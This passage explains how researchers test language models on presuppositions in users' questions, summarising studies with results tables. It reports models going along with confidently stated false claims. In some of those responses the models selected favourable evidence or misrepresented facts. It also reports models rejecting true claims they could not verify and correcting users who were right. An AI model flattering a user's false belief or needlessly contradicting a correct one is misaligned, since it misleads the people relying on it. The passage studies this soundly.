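A larger shift isn't always better. With "both", people's shift may be close to zero, in which case a model with a shift of 0.80 would drop the presupposition far too easily. The final score should therefore be the average distance between the model's shift and people's, calculated separately for each trigger. A random guesser also has a shift of zero and could score well on "both", so the researcher needs to report the four probabilities as well.

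Even a close match with people's answers wouldn't prove that a model reasons as they do. The models in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* matched human answers to conditionals but failed when the researchers changed a detail. Priya's items would need similar checks, such as a version in which it is her brother who lives above the office.

### False presuppositions in users' questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "When did Einstein stop teaching at Cambridge?" To answer well, the model must detect the presupposition that he taught there, determine that it is false, and tell the user. Projection tests cover only the first step. They also treat the presupposition as something to accept, since the correct label is "entailment". In a conversation like this one, the model should attribute the presupposition to the user without accepting it.

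Experiments suggest that checking whether a presupposition is true is often harder than finding it. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) gave models presuppositions that people had written out or that the researchers had taken from a database, so the models only had to judge whether each one was true. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash without its reasoning mode.

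| Source of the presuppositions | False ones rejected | True ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about cancer, no outside information | 93% | 33% |
| Questions about cancer, with web search | 96% | 31% |
| Questions made from a database, no outside information | 92% | 74% |
| Questions made from a database, with web search | 94% | 76% |

Gemini rejected most of the true presuppositions about cancer, and web search didn't help. Wang and colleagues think models tend to reject whatever they can't verify. If a test contains only false presuppositions, this tendency looks like skill.

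The researchers also compared complete methods for answering questions on four benchmarks. In one, they simply asked the model to answer. In others, they told it to look for false presuppositions, or had it list the presuppositions and check each one. Methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions generally did worse on ordinary questions, because the model corrected users who were right.

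To find out how much this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. They then weighted the scores to match:

> Expected score = 0.13 × score on false presuppositions + 0.87 × score on true ones

With these weights, simply asking the model to answer worked best. Checking first whether the question contains a false presupposition worked worst on all four benchmarks, although it was among the best methods for detecting false presuppositions.

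By a rough calculation from the cancer figures, if 13% of presuppositions are false, Gemini without outside information judges about 41% of them correctly (0.13 × 93% + 0.87 × 33%). A system that accepted every presupposition would judge 87% correctly, but it would never correct a false belief.

Isolated sentences don't reveal model A's failure because they include no cancelling contexts. A test made up mostly of false presuppositions has the opposite problem, because it doesn't reveal the harm a model does by being too suspicious of them. An even split between supporting and cancelling contexts would also mislead if someone treated the total score as a prediction of everyday performance. Researchers can avoid this by reporting a score for each kind of context, so that users can apply their own weights.

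The weights should also depend on how much harm each mistake does. Accepting a false belief about cancer treatment may do far more harm than needlessly questioning a true one. The 13% figure comes from only 100 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues expect the rate to be higher in fields like medicine, where users know less.

#### How firmly the user states a claim

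Other studies test whether models resist false claims when users express them more confidently. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi found that InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot all failed to challenge many false health claims. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Guo, Xu and Ritter that models also reinforce misinformation implicit in general-knowledge questions.

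Sathyanathan and colleagues extended the health study to about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and to models that reason at length before they answer. They put each claim into five requests, which they call levels of presupposition. The table shows how often three models, with reasoning switched on, disagreed with false claims. The examples are shortened.

| Level | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
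|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Can you verify whether the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile? | 84% | 79% | 79% |
| 1 | It has come to my attention that it is; can you tell me more? | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| 2 | It is widely accepted that it is. Can you provide further evidence? | 76% | 67% | 63% |
| 3 | I have found credible sources; could you help me write an article confirming this? | 70% | 61% | 50% |
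| 4 | Compile a comprehensive report confirming that it is. | 59% | 63% | 30% |

The models with reasoning failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five levels. Reasoning raised each model's overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The researchers ran GPT-5 Mini in December 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in January 2026, so these figures don't cover the strongest models available now.

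The levels vary how firmly the user puts the claim, not the trigger, so the results can't show whether models handle "stop" better than "both". At several levels the user only reports having heard or read the claim, which isn't a presupposition in the linguist's sense. Levels 3 and 4 also ask for an article or a report, so some of the drop may come from models following an instruction to write in favour of the claim. Neither level 0 nor level 1 asks for an article, so the difference between them is easier to interpret. All three models challenged fewer false claims at level 1.

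With true claims, accuracy rose instead, from 80% at level 0 to 91% at level 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed more as the user became more confident, whether or not the claim was true.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, the model selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In many cases, the model seems to have recognised the user's belief and gone along with it, rather than failed to notice it.

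A model with a high projection score could therefore answer such questions well or badly. A model that always infers the presupposition will notice that the user thinks Einstein taught at Cambridge, but it may accept this as fact. Sensitivity to context could also help or hurt. A model should use earlier remarks to work out what the user takes for granted, but it shouldn't change its mind about where the Sphinx is because the user sounds confident. To find out whether projection scores predict anything useful, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of test, with the same triggers and facts, and none of these studies did so.
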